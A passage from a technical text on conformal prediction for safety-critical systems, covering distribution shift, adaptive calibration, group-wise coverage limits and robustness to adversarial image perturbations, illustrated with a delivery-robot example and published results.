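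Engineers have to estimate the weights from unlabelled deployment inputs. If their estimate describes a distribution at distance ε from the true one, they again lose up to ε of coverage. A target of α = 0.001 thus requires weights accurate to well within a thousandth, which is hard to show for camera images. Barber and colleagues add that the method has no coverage guarantee of its own if engineers use it when no shift has occurred.

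Weighting cannot help with an input that never occurred in calibration, such as snow after a July calibration. It also fails when the same input corresponds to a different true value. For example, if the bollards at the new site are half as tall as those at the old one, a short bollard 2 metres away can look like a tall one 4 metres away, so the range estimator reports twice the true distance. The images from the new site may resemble the old ones, in which case every weight is close to 1 and the weighted bound is as wrong as the ordinary one.

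### Giving recent cases more weight

Barber and her co-authors use weights that don't depend on the inputs. The engineers fix a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for example by giving older cases less weight, and compute q from the weighted scores as before, with a weight of 1 for the new case. For independent cases, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2(w̃₁d₁ + … + w̃ₙdₙ),

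where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights, including the new case's. The proof swaps case i with the new case, which disturbs two positions in the sequence and explains the factor of 2. A more general version covers dependent cases too.

This weighted version of conformal prediction doesn't require engineers to know what is changing, and it loses no coverage if nothing is. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the approach from controlling how often predictions miss to controlling average loss.

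The weights again reduce the effective sample size. If all the weights are zero, the coverage loss is zero, but the interval contains every possible value. Strict targets leave little room to lower the weights. For α = 0.001, a finite bound needs at least 999 trips. Suppose the engineers use only the latest 999, with equal weight, and the distribution moves by at most d with each trip. The average calibration trip is 500 trips old, so the loss is at most about 1,000d. To keep the loss to 0.001 or less, d must be at most one in a million per trip, or 0.1% a day for a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day. The engineers can't measure drift this slow, so they have to assume that the distribution moves no faster.

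### Allowing for the worst case

Engineers can also choose a set of distributions that deployment might follow and calibrate for the worst of them. To cover every distribution within total variation distance ε of the calibration distribution, they run conformal prediction at level α − ε, which is possible only if ε is smaller than α. For the range estimator, allowing for a distance of 10⁻⁴ leaves a level of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and raises the number of failure-free trips required from 9,985 to 14,978. No number of trips is enough for a distance of 0.01, because it exceeds α.

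A limit on ratios suits strict targets better. If no kind of case becomes more than Γ times as common as it was in calibration, no event becomes more than Γ times as probable, and the engineers can calibrate at α/Γ. Allowing any kind of trip to become up to twice as common requires about 20,000 failure-free trips, and allowing up to ten times requires about 100,000. But a kind of trip that never occurred before breaks the assumption for any Γ.

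Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe earlier work by Maxime Cauchois and colleagues that does the same for a broad family of distance measures. They note that this approach uses no deployment data to estimate the size of the shift. Someone has to choose the size of the set, and the guarantee depends entirely on that choice.

### Adjusting the bound during use

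Gibbs and Candès avoid that choice by learning from each miss. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, replaces the fixed α with a working level αₜ that changes after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the bound failed at step t and 0 if it held, and γ is a step size. The working level falls after a failure, which widens the next bound, and rises slightly after a success, which narrows it. If the level falls below 0, the bound is infinite, and if it rises above 1, the prediction set is empty.

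The long-run guarantee follows from three steps:

1. The working level always stays between −γ and 1+γ. One step changes it by less than γ. Below 0 the bound is infinite and can't fail, so the level has to rise. Above 1 the empty set always fails, so the level has to fall.
2. Adding up the updates over T steps gives αₜ at the end as α₁ + γ(Tα − M), where M is the number of misses.
3. The miss rate M/T therefore differs from α by the total change in the working level divided by γT, which is at most (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(γT).

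The argument makes no assumption about the data, so it holds even if an opponent chooses every case. With T = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and α = α₁ = 0.1, the limit is 0.91/100, or 0.0091, so the miss rate lies between 9.1% and 10.9%. With α = α₁ = 0.001, the limit is 0.0101, about ten times the target.

Only an excess of misses matters for safety, and the guarantee against that is much better. The working level can't fall below −γ, so the miss rate is at most α + (α₁ + γ)/(γT). In the strict example this is 0.00111, or at most 11 misses in 10,000 steps, whatever the data. The method achieves this by returning useless bounds for long periods. The first miss lowers the working level from 0.001 to about −0.009, and the level then rises by only 0.00001 per step. For about 900 steps the bound is infinite and the robot can't rely on any distance. A step size of 0.0001 avoids this but raises the limit on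 the miss rate over 10,000 steps to 0.0021.

Step size is a problem for loose targets too. A small step adapts slowly and a large one can make coverage oscillate, according to *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), which lists four later methods that address this.

A correct long-run average also doesn't guarantee coverage at the next step. A method that returned an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage. Misses can also come in runs. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009, so a sudden shift can cause 12 misses in a row before the level drops from 0.1 to below zero and the bound becomes infinite. If the steps are camera frames, 12 misses take 1.2 seconds, in which the delivery robot travels 3.6 metres, more than the 3 metres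 it needs to stop. After a stretch with few misses, the working level would be higher and the run could be longer.

Gibbs and Candès prove a result about most individual steps, but it needs much stronger assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists them: the size of the shift is known, a hidden Markov model (a system that switches between unseen states) generates the data, and nobody refits the prediction model. That paper replaces the result with one that needs none of these assumptions, but the new result bounds how closely the working level follows its ideal value over a stretch of time, not the chance of a miss at a particular step.

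The method works well when users want long-run averages. Gibbs and Candès applied it to the volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving two-year windows. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target for all of them, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed level failed badly. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the same update to safety analysis with world models, networks that predict how a system's surroundings will develop.

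With stock prices, the true answer is also available soon after each prediction, which is not the case in many safety applications. The update requires errₜ, and the robot can compute it only if another instrument measures the true distance. If that instrument were on board and reliable, the robot could brake on its readings instead. If people label the day's trips overnight, the working level stays the same for 1,000 trips. If labelling stops, the level is no longer updated and the guarantee no longer holds.

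### When the controller causes the shift

Feedback shift comes from the system's own decisions rather than from outside. Engineers can cause it when they calibrate a component under one controller and then design a new controller around the resulting conformal bound, because the new controller changes the inputs on which the bound depends.

Suppose a narrow gate on the robot's path prevents it from braking until its measured distance to the obstacle is 3.4 metres. The engineers calibrate the range estimator at 2 metres per second and find an error bound of 0.25 metres. That leaves 3.15 metres for stopping, enough for a speed of 3.07 metres per second, so they raise the speed. But the faster robot takes blurrier pictures, and its errors now reach 0.46 metres. With an error that large, it starts braking at a true distance of 2.94 metres, needs 3.15 metres to stop, and hits the obstacle at about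 0.8 metres per second. The calibration and the proof about the controller were both correct, but the calibration was done at a lower speed than the one the proof was used to justify.

One response is to repeat the cycle. The engineers design for an error of 0.46 metres, which lowers the speed to 2.97 metres per second, and calibrate again at that speed. If the new bound is 0.44 metres, they can stop, because they designed the controller that produced the data for a larger error. In general, they can stop once the bound measured under the controller they will deploy is no larger than the error they designed it for, even if another cycle would change the speed and the bound.

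Every round needs fresh trips and its own share of δ. With up to five rounds and 95% confidence overall, each round takes about 15,300 failure-free trips instead of 9,985. Proving a limit on how strongly the errors depend on the controller can save rounds. For example, if an extra metre per second never adds more than 0.3 metres to a trip's largest error, the bound of 0.25 metres at 2 metres per second implies a bound of 0.55 metres at 3 metres per second. But that limit is a claim about the camera and the network, so it needs its own evidence.

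Researchers have also adapted weighted conformal prediction to this problem. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses feedback covariate shift, in which the distribution of the next input depends on the data already collected. For example, an algorithm that proposes molecules for a laboratory to test uses earlier results to choose the next ones. If it picks molecules at random with probabilities it computes itself, the engineers know how likely each choice was and can calculate the weights exactly. The paper's general result covers any joint distribution of the data, but computing the weights requires knowing that distribution. The delivery robot's engineers can't calculate the weights this way, because its controller chooses only a speed. The picture depends on the scene, the light and the camera, and nobody knows the density of pictures at either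 speed.

The same effect can occur with software agents, because blocking an action can change what an agent proposes next. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that records of an agent running without the block may not be enough to determine its risk with the block in place.

### Two tests across datasets

In June 2026, Kotte calibrated confidence thresholds for language models on one dataset and used them on another, in 16 combinations of model and dataset. Models calibrated on news articles had to find names in social media posts or Wikipedia text, and models calibrated on trivia had to answer search-engine questions. Models could withhold answers, and the target was an average loss of at most 10% on the answers they released. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of the 16 runs. An adaptive method also missed it in 14 runs at each of seven step sizes. The exceptions were runs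 in which the model released almost nothing.

The shift only partly explains these failures. In Kotte's main results, no name-finding or question-answering setting could be certified at 10% even on its own dataset. The new datasets were harder still, with average losses of 40% to 84% if the models answered everything, so any method would have had to withhold many answers.

The adaptive result is also weak evidence about Gibbs and Candès's method, because the update that Kotte prints works in the wrong direction. After a bad answer, it lowers the confidence threshold, which releases more answers. This fits the results on social media posts, for instance, where the smallest model released 99% of its outputs with an average loss of 53%. Reversing the update would help only partly, because the update counts a withheld answer as zero loss. A model could release a fifth of its answers with an average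 loss of 50% and still meet a 10% target over all questions. Kotte reports that adaptation did help with gradual shifts, reducing violations from 15 of 25 settings to 1, but someone should repeat that test with the corrected update.

Kotte also tried an anytime-valid monitor, whose error limits hold simultaneously at all times. It releases an answer only at a threshold where its upper limit on the loss is below the target. On the 16 transfers it certified no threshold, so it avoided violations only by withholding every answer. On easier tasks it released between 65% and 97% of answers while keeping the loss within the target. The monitor needs the true answers for withheld outputs as well as released ones. Kotte proves that without them, no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee its target under arbitrary shift, because the first answer it releases may be wrong and it cannot detect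 this beforehand.

Li published a simpler test in August, using the traffic classifier from the two-step security agent. Li calibrated six models on each of two network datasets and tested each on 2,000 cases from the other. None of the prediction sets contained the true category in any of the 12 combinations. The models' best guesses were right in 0.6% to 78% of cases, so even a fairly accurate classifier had no coverage.

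The cause was the models' confidence on familiar traffic. They were almost certain of the right answer there, so calibration produced a very strict threshold. One model had to give the true category a probability of at least 98.8% to include it in the set, but on the new traffic it never gave that category more than 86.6%. As a result, between 96% and 100% of the prediction sets were empty. An empty set is always a miss, so under exchangeability empty sets can be no more common than the permitted misses. An operator could therefore have seen from the empty sets within minutes, without any labels, that something was wrong. An agent that passes empty sets to a person would have been safe in most of these cases, though it would have automated almost nothing. Sets that look normal but are wrong are more dangerous, and they made up about 4% of cases in the worst combination.

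### Watching a stream for shift

A conformal test martingale turns such warning signs into a formal test of exchangeability as cases arrive. Vovk and others developed the approach, which Barber and colleagues mention as a separate use of conformal methods. For each new case, the engineers rank its score among all the scores so far and convert the rank to a number p between 0 and 1, where a small p means an unusually large score. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these numbers are independent and uniformly distributed.

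The engineers then bet against exchangeability, as the gambler does in the betting bound. After each case they multiply their capital by a factor that depends on p and would average 1 if p were uniform. For example, the factor could be 11 when p is at most 0.001 and 0.99 otherwise. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, so the engineers can check it after every trip.

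If a shift increases the miss rate from 0.001 to 0.011, this bet triggers the alarm after somewhat more than 200 labelled trips on average. Smaller shifts take far longer to detect. If the range estimator's miss rate doubles from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴, even the best possible bet needs more than 25,000 trips on average. The robot fleet takes most of a month to make that many trips, and the bound fails more than 15 times in that period. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the bound still holds.

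If the stream starts with the first deployment case, such a test checks only whether deployment cases are exchangeable with one another, so it cannot detect a constant gap between a simulator and the real world. To detect that gap, the engineers must start the stream with the calibration cases. Slow drift is hard to detect because the test compares each new score with recent scores that have already drifted. If the test bets on large scores, its accumulated evidence falls when scores shrink. If a harmful shift follows, the test has to regain that evidence before it can raise an alarm.

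Engineers who can't obtain labels can run the test on the inputs or on the network's confidence. This would have detected Li's shift almost at once, but it would have missed the short bollards, which look exactly like the tall ones on camera and produce the same confidence.

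## Average coverage and the rare cases that matter

Even with no distribution shift, a valid bound can fail every time the robot meets a particular kind of scene. The misses within a group of cases are only part of all the misses, so P(group) × P(miss | group) is at most α. Dividing by the group's probability gives

P(miss | group) ≤ α / P(group).

Suppose the engineers calibrate the obstacle detector at α = 0.01, and 1% of trips include a hazardous scene, such as a child sitting on the path. The limit on the miss rate for those trips is 0.01/0.01, or 100%. The detector can miss the hazard on every such trip and still have 99% coverage, provided it makes no mistakes on other trips. The detector's stricter budget of 6 × 10⁻⁴ lowers the limit for such scenes to 6%, but it doesn't limit the miss rate for any scene that occurs on fewer than 6 trips in 10,000.

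The overall limit of one unsafe trip in 1,000 still holds in these examples. But nearly all the unsafe trips could involve one group, such as wheelchair users, and an operator may find that unacceptable.

### Components that act only in selected situations

Suppose the robot has a backup range estimator, which it uses on the 2% of trips when the main one reports low confidence. The backup's bound fails on at most 1% of all trips, whether or not the robot uses it. These failures could all occur on trips that use the backup, in which case the robot would rely on a wrong backup estimate on half of those trips, or 1% of all trips. This is 50 times the 0.02% an engineer would get by multiplying the two figures. Multiplying is valid only if the 1% bound holds within the trips that use the backup.

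The problem can be worse when the network's output selects the situations. Suppose the robot waits at a road and crosses when a network reports a gap in traffic. There is a real gap at 1% of the moments when the robot looks, and the network reports all of these. It also reports a gap at another 1% of moments, when there is none. The network is right 99% of the time, but half of the gaps it reports don't exist. The engineers therefore need to calibrate on moments when the network reports a gap, because the robot acts only on those.

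### Why no method covers every input

The ideal bound would hold separately for each input x, whatever the distribution:

P(true answer in the prediction set | input = x) ≥ 1 − α.

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can promise this at a finite sample size, and Vovk proved a version that also covers classifiers. Both results concern inputs whose exact value has probability zero, as with continuous measurements. If a method has the property above, then for any distribution and almost every such input:

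- When the answer is a number, the prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1−α over the calibration draw.
- When the answer is a label, each possible label is in the set with probability at least 1−α. With 100 labels and α = 0.05, the set contains at least 95 labels on average.

The proof compares two distributions that are almost impossible to tell apart from the calibration data. Suppose that, for pictures close to x, the method returns an interval no longer than 2 metres with probability clearly above α. Choose a set of these pictures so improbable that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them. The second distribution is the same as the first, except that the true answers for pictures in this set are spread evenly over an enormous range. The calibration data look the same under both distributions, so the method still returns a short interval for these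 pictures with probability above α, but under the second distribution that interval almost always misses the true answer. The method therefore fails to meet its guarantee for these pictures unless its intervals are almost always enormous.

There are finitely many digital pictures, so they are not strictly continuous. The argument still works for any one picture whose probability times n is negligible, because the calibration set will almost never contain it.

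Engineers can avoid the impossibility by assuming that similar inputs have similar error distributions, but the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free. Lei and Wasserman give a method that, under assumptions of this kind, has coverage at each input that approaches the target as data accumulate.

### The price of covering every large group

A weaker requirement is coverage of at least 1−α within every group that makes up at least a share s of all cases. By the group inequality, engineers can meet it by running ordinary conformal prediction at the stricter level αs. With this method, 95% coverage in every group with at least a tenth of the cases requires 99.5% coverage overall.

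*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves that little improvement is possible when inputs are continuous. Its theorem implies that the average interval is at least 1−α times as long as the shortest one with marginal miscoverage αs, even if the shortest one is computed from the true distribution. With α = 0.05, a better method can therefore reduce the average length by at most 5%.

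The reason is that "every group" includes groups made up of failures. If no two pictures are identical, any set of cases can be defined as a group by listing its pictures, including the tenth of cases with the largest errors. Coverage of 95% within that tenth means at most 0.5% of all cases are misses.

The range estimator has a failure-rate budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴. To guarantee that rate within every group that makes up 1% of trips, the engineers would have to calibrate at 3 × 10⁻⁶. That would take about a million failure-free trips, or 2.7 years for the fleet.

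Prediction intervals can be shorter if coverage is required only for a restricted family of groups. Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide in every possible way. With n calibration cases, if the VC dimension is at least 2n+2, their lower limit on length still applies to methods that must work for all exchangeable data. For example, a family might contain every group of pictures within some pixel distance of a central picture. For colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels, its VC dimension is about 1.8 million, so the limit would still apply with up to about 900,000 calibration cases. Groups defined in the same way by three measurements, such as illumination, rain and speed, have a VC dimension of only 4.

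### Calibrating named groups separately

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists coverage by group and by label among the feasible alternatives to coverage at every input. The simplest method is to sort the calibration cases into non-overlapping categories and compute a separate q for each. Vovk proved that the miss rate within each category is then at most α, averaged over calibration sets. Lei and Wasserman explain that this works because we can observe a group with positive probability repeatedly, but not a single value of a continuous input.

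Each category needs enough cases of its own. Vovk advises keeping typical categories above about 100 cases, which suits a target error rate such as 5%, but stricter targets need far more.

Suppose the robot's engineers keep the detector's overall budget of 6 × 10⁻⁴ and also require that it fail on at most 1% of trips in each of ten scene types. They assign each trip to the rarest type that applies.

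| Scene type | Share of trips | Failure rate the overall bound permits | Days to collect 492 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 60% | 0.1% | Not needed |
| Overcast | 15% | 0.4% | Not needed |
| Darkness | 10% | 0.6% | Not needed |
| Rain | 7% | 0.9% | Not needed |
| Low sun | 4% | 1.5% | 12 |
| Crowds | 2% | 3% | 25 |
| Wet ground at dusk | 1% | 6% | 49 |
| Fog | 0.6% | 10% | 82 |
| Snow | 0.3% | 20% | 164 |
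| Glass doors | 0.1% | 60% | 492 |

The overall bound already guarantees the 1% limit for the four most common types. The other six each need their own test, which makes seven tests with the overall one. For 95% confidence in all seven together, each uses δ = 0.05/7. The overall test then needs 8,234 failure-free trips, and the test for each rare type needs 492. The same trips can count towards both the overall test and the test for their type.

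The engineers need only 2,952 trips of the rare types, but at 1,000 ordinary trips a day, they would wait 16 months for enough trips with glass doors. They could send the robot to glass doors deliberately, but 492 visits to one door would show only that the detector works on that door, so the doors must be a random sample of those the robot will encounter. If the operator wanted every type to meet the overall limit of 6 × 10⁻⁴, each type would need 8,828 failure-free trips, and collecting the glass-door trips would take 24 years.

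Bounds on each type also protect against one kind of distribution shift. If the detector fails on at most 1% of trips of every type, it fails on at most 1% of trips in any mixture of them. The limit still holds if the operator moves the robot to a snowier site, as long as snowy trips there resemble those in the test.

The engineers can test one detector threshold on each type of scene without the robot knowing which type it is in, but the robot must know this to use a different threshold for each type. It can measure fog, but it can't recognise every glass door, because the detector misses some of them. The engineers can instead use the most cautious threshold everywhere, though this causes more false alarms.

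### Overlapping groups

A trip can be both dark and rainy, and an operator may want coverage in darkness and in rain without a separate test for every combination. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, give a method for any finite list of groups that can be identified from the input, including overlapping ones. It replaces the single threshold q with one that depends on the groups:

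1. Give each group an adjustable number. The threshold for a case is the sum of the numbers for the groups it belongs to.
2. For a new input, guess the unknown score and add the new case to the calibration cases.
3. Choose the numbers that minimise a total penalty. A score above its threshold costs 1−α per unit of difference, and a score below it costs α per unit.
4. Keep every candidate answer whose score, used as the guess in step 2, is no larger than the resulting threshold.

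If a single group contains every case, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. With several groups, the penalty is minimized only if at most a share α of the scores in each group exceed their thresholds. If a group had more than that, raising its number would reduce the penalty. The calculation treats the new case like all the others, so within each group the probability that its score exceeds its threshold is also at most α.

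If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage in a group G exceeds the target by at most (number of groups)/((n+1) × P(G)), where n is the number of calibration cases and P(G) is the group's share of all cases. With ten groups, 9,999 calibration cases and a group that makes up 1% of cases, this limit is 10 percentage points. Coverage can't exceed a 99% target by more than 1 point anyway, so the limit doesn't restrict how cautious the bound can be, and the bound may be too wide to use. Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that adding irrelevant features made the prediction sets larger.

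The same method covers families of distribution shifts. Coverage within a group is the special case in which deployment contains only that group. The method covers every reweighting in a chosen family at once, whereas weighted conformal prediction corrects for one known shift.

However, the guarantee is only marginal. A method by Christopher Jung and co-authors, described by Gibbs and colleagues, gives a calibration-conditional guarantee for overlapping groups. Its limit on coverage error is an unspecified constant times the fourth root of (ln(1/δ) + d ln n)/(n P(G)²), where d is the number of groups. For the example above with δ = 0.05, the root is about 3 before multiplying by the constant. Coverage can't be wrong by more than 1, so the limit is no help here.

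Jung's method is part of a line of work related to multicalibration, which originally required predicted probabilities to be correct on average within many overlapping groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to groups that depend on the true answer as well as the input. Its error limit is also loose for rare groups. For a group with 1% of cases, an α of 0.01 and 95% confidence, one term alone would require about 860 million calibration cases to bring the limit down to one percentage point. Testing a fixed threshold separately on that group takes 299 cases from the group with no failures, which means collecting about 30,000 cases overall. The methods may do much better in practice than these worst-case limits, but a safety argument can include only what the limits support.

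Some methods infer the groups instead of requiring them as input. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group a case came from. One of its guarantees requires this classifier to be multicalibrated, so a safety argument that relies on that guarantee also needs evidence that the classifier is multicalibrated.

### Measured gaps

Vovk tested conformal prediction on spam filtering with 4,601 messages, using 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing in each of eight random splits. At a 5% target, the average miss rate was 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. Calibrating the two labels separately brought the rates to 5.10% and 5.15%.

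In a more recent test, Kotte (2026) ran three language models in sequence, and joint calibration left 18 of the 500 news sentences uncovered, or 3.6%. When Kotte sorted the sentences into fifths by the name finder's score, all 18 were in the hardest fifth, where coverage was 82%. Under the group inequality, the miss rate in any fifth can be at most 3.6%/20%, or 18%, so this fifth did as badly as possible given the average. The scoring method partly explains why the misses were concentrated there, because a high score also makes a sentence count as uncovered.

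Kotte's results by type of name avoid that problem. Coverage was 97.3% for people and 91.2% for a miscellaneous category, though that category had only 57 cases and about five misses. When each model was calibrated separately, coverage was 84.0% for people and 71.9% for the miscellaneous category. As before, "covered" means only that the models were confident.

Image classifiers show similar gaps. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) measured coverage by diagnosis on HAM10K, a set of about 10,000 skin images. The overall guarantee held, but coverage exceeded the target only for harmless moles and fell below it for every other class, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. About 11% of the images show melanoma, so a classifier could meet a 90% overall target while missing 90% of melanomas, if it covered every other image.

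Gibbs and colleagues studied microscope images of cells from 51 experiments, where a network had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. The network's developers had trained it on 37 of the experiments, and the researchers randomly divided images from the other 14 for calibration and testing. At a 90% target, the coverage of split conformal prediction varied widely between experiments and between the four cell types. New images carry no label for their experiment, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which experiment an image came from and used the predicted probabilities in place of groups. Coverage was then close to the target for every experiment and cell type.

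Calibrating each group separately can make coverage worse when groups are small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) audited predictions of how Alzheimer's disease develops. Ordinary calibration gave too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups, and separate calibration did so in 71%. For one rare subgroup, the separately calibrated band shrank to a fifth of the usual width and missed the target. The conformal rule requires an infinite band for a group with too few cases, so a narrow band for such a group carries no guarantee.

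### Groups that nobody has named

Group-wise calibration needs a list of groups, and critics can object that the important ones are often unknown until an accident happens. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

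But engineers could easily have named that group in advance. Hazard analysis is a systematic way to do so, and engineers can then declare an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system may operate. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, apply both to a self-parking car. They start from the hazard that the car fails to detect an object, trace its possible causes with a fault tree, and link these causes to measurable conditions. The conditions include five levels of outdoor light, five of fog, three each of rain, snow and speed, and two of vehicle lighting.

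These 21 levels combine into 1,350 scene types. Showing a failure rate of at most 1% in each, with 95% confidence overall, would take about 1.4 million failure-free cases. Many combinations never occur, but the engineers would have to decide which ones to test. Testing the 21 levels separately takes far fewer cases, but a detector that passes the tests for heavy rain and for twilight may still fail when the two occur together.

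The first list of conditions can also be wrong. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance recommend running simulations to look for failures within the declared limits, then learning new limits from the results. Simulation can expose a dangerous condition before it causes an accident, if the simulator reproduces that condition. The learned limits also need review. One of their example rules excludes speeds above 44 km/h under certain light and fog, while another permits speeds above 57 km/h under the same light and fog if rain is not too heavy.

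Engineers can also search test results for groups with poor coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a common method that scans slices of the input data for the one with the worst coverage. With too little test data, this method exaggerates the problem, because some slice will look bad by chance. Engineers should therefore check any suspicious group on fresh cases.

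Hazard analysis works best for conditions that people already know how to describe, such as fog. A network may also fail on a pattern of reflections or an unusual coat that no analyst would list. The group inequality still applies to these cases because it covers every group at once, named or not. If the robot's engineers show that the detector fails on at most 1 trip in 10,000, it fails on at most 1% of trips in any group that makes up at least 1% of trips. Showing this takes 29,956 failure-free trips, or a month of operation. Establishing the same 1% bound for scenes that occur on one trip in 10,000 would take eight years.

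## Bounds under deliberate attack

The limits for rare groups assume that rare scenes stay rare. Suppose the obstacle detector fails on 1 trip in 10,000, always because of one kind of patterned box. Anyone who discovers this can put such a box on the path every day. The engineers measured the failure rate correctly, but it reflects how often these boxes appear when nobody is trying to cause a collision.

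Exchangeability fails once someone selects or alters the cases. How far engineers can restore the guarantee depends on what the attacker can change.

| What the attacker can change | What engineers can still guarantee |
|---|---|
| Each new input, within a set distance | Average coverage, if they calibrate for the worst permitted change |
| A limited number of calibration cases | Average coverage, with a larger q |
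| The whole sequence of cases over time | Long-run miss rates, if the true answers arrive |
| Anything at all | Only what they have proved for every input |

In the last row, the deployment distribution may have nothing in common with the calibration distribution, so no statistical bound holds. Verified code still works. For example, a speed limiter can hold the robot to 3 metres per second whatever the camera shows, but it can't detect obstacles.

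### Replacing each score with its worst case

Suppose an attacker can change a picture by a distance of at most r, without changing the true answer. The usual distance is the square root of the sum of all squared changes in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Engineers can then calibrate as follows:

1. For each calibration picture, find the highest nonconformity score that any permitted change could produce.
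2. Compute q from these worst-case scores in the usual way.
3. In use, apply q to the picture as it arrives.

The proof adds one step to the rank argument. The worst-case scores of the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, because the same rule produces all of them from unaltered pictures. So the new case's worst-case score is at most q with probability at least 1−α. The attacked picture's score can't exceed that worst-case score, so it is also at most q with probability at least 1−α.

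Engineers can also leave the calibration unchanged and do the extra computation when the system is in use. For each candidate answer, they find the lowest score over all pictures within distance r of the one received, and keep the answer if that score is at most q. Those pictures include the unaltered one, so the true answer's lowest score can't exceed its original score. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) point out in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* that the defender must search over the reverse of the attacker's changes. For example, if an attacker can insert words into a text, the defender must consider every text obtained by deleting words from the one received.

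For the range estimator, a trip's worst-case score is the largest overestimate in any frame under any permitted change. The engineers still need 9,985 trips, but q is larger. The bound then covers attacks on every frame, as long as the false readings don't steer the robot into positions that never occurred in calibration.

### Computing the worst case

Nobody can try every permitted change, so engineers need a method that limits the score over all of them. Asaf Gendler and colleagues proposed the first for conformal prediction in 2022, using randomised smoothing. They add random noise to many copies of a picture and average the scores. Two similar pictures produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their averages must be close, whatever network computes the scores. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and scores between 0 and 1, an attack can raise an average score g to at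 most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) + r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, an average score of 0.30 can rise to 0.49 at most. The engineers raise the threshold q by the same rule.

The original guarantee had a gap because it treated an average over a finite number of noisy copies as exact. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) closed it by accounting for the sampling error. The corrected method often returned every possible label, so the paper also introduced a fitted transformation of the scores to shrink the prediction sets.

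In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) replaced the noise with a neural-network verifier that bounds the score over all permitted changes. They attacked test images from three standard datasets, using a distance of 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the others. The target coverage was 90%. Each cell gives the measured coverage and the average number of labels per prediction set.

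| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | TinyImageNet (200 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.8%, 1.7 | 89.0%, 6.7 | 88.6%, 38.2 |
| Corrected smoothing | 100%, 10 | 100%, 100 | 100%, 200 |
| Corrected smoothing with transformation | 98.3%, 8.4 | 92.5%, 26.4 | 93.1%, 90.6 |
| Verifier during calibration | 99.5%, 5.0 | 98.3%, 23.7 | 96.5%, 77.8 |
| Verifier in use | 98.6%, 4.5 | 97.1%, 22.5 | 95.8%, 72.5 |

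The verifier gave smaller sets than smoothing, but even the best protected sets were 1.9 to 3.4 times as large as the unprotected ones, and the attack lowered the unprotected method's coverage by only one or two percentage points. The case for protection is stronger in one of their simulated games, where a network predicted an interval for the total reward. The attack reduced unprotected coverage there to 74.5%, and the verifier raised it to 98.5% with intervals about 75% longer. The damage depends heavily on the network and the attack. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski attacked an unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, coverage fell almost to zero at very small distances.

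Verification is also slow, especially for larger networks. Jeary and colleagues needed about 0.5 seconds per picture for their CIFAR-10 network and 7.2 seconds for their CIFAR-100 network. The delivery robot receives a frame every 0.1 seconds, so its engineers would have to run the verifier during calibration.

### Making smoothing cheaper

Smoothing works with networks of any size, but early versions needed up to 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this to about 150 on CIFAR-10. They calculate the share of noisy copies whose score passes a fixed threshold, instead of averaging the scores. A yes/no count has a tighter confidence limit than an average, and a single robustness calculation covers all cases.

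*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only one noisy copy, because it applies the smoothing limit to the coverage probability instead of to each score. If conformal prediction on noisy pictures has coverage 1−α′, coverage under attack is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α′) − r/σ). To keep 90% coverage under attack with r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, engineers calibrate for 96.3%. The noise must be fresh each time and unknown to the attacker.

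The next table gives their set sizes for ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. The calibration levels follow from the formula.

| Distance r | Calibration level for 90% under attack | Average labels per set | Sets with at most 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 91.9% | 14 | 43% |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 34 | 29% |
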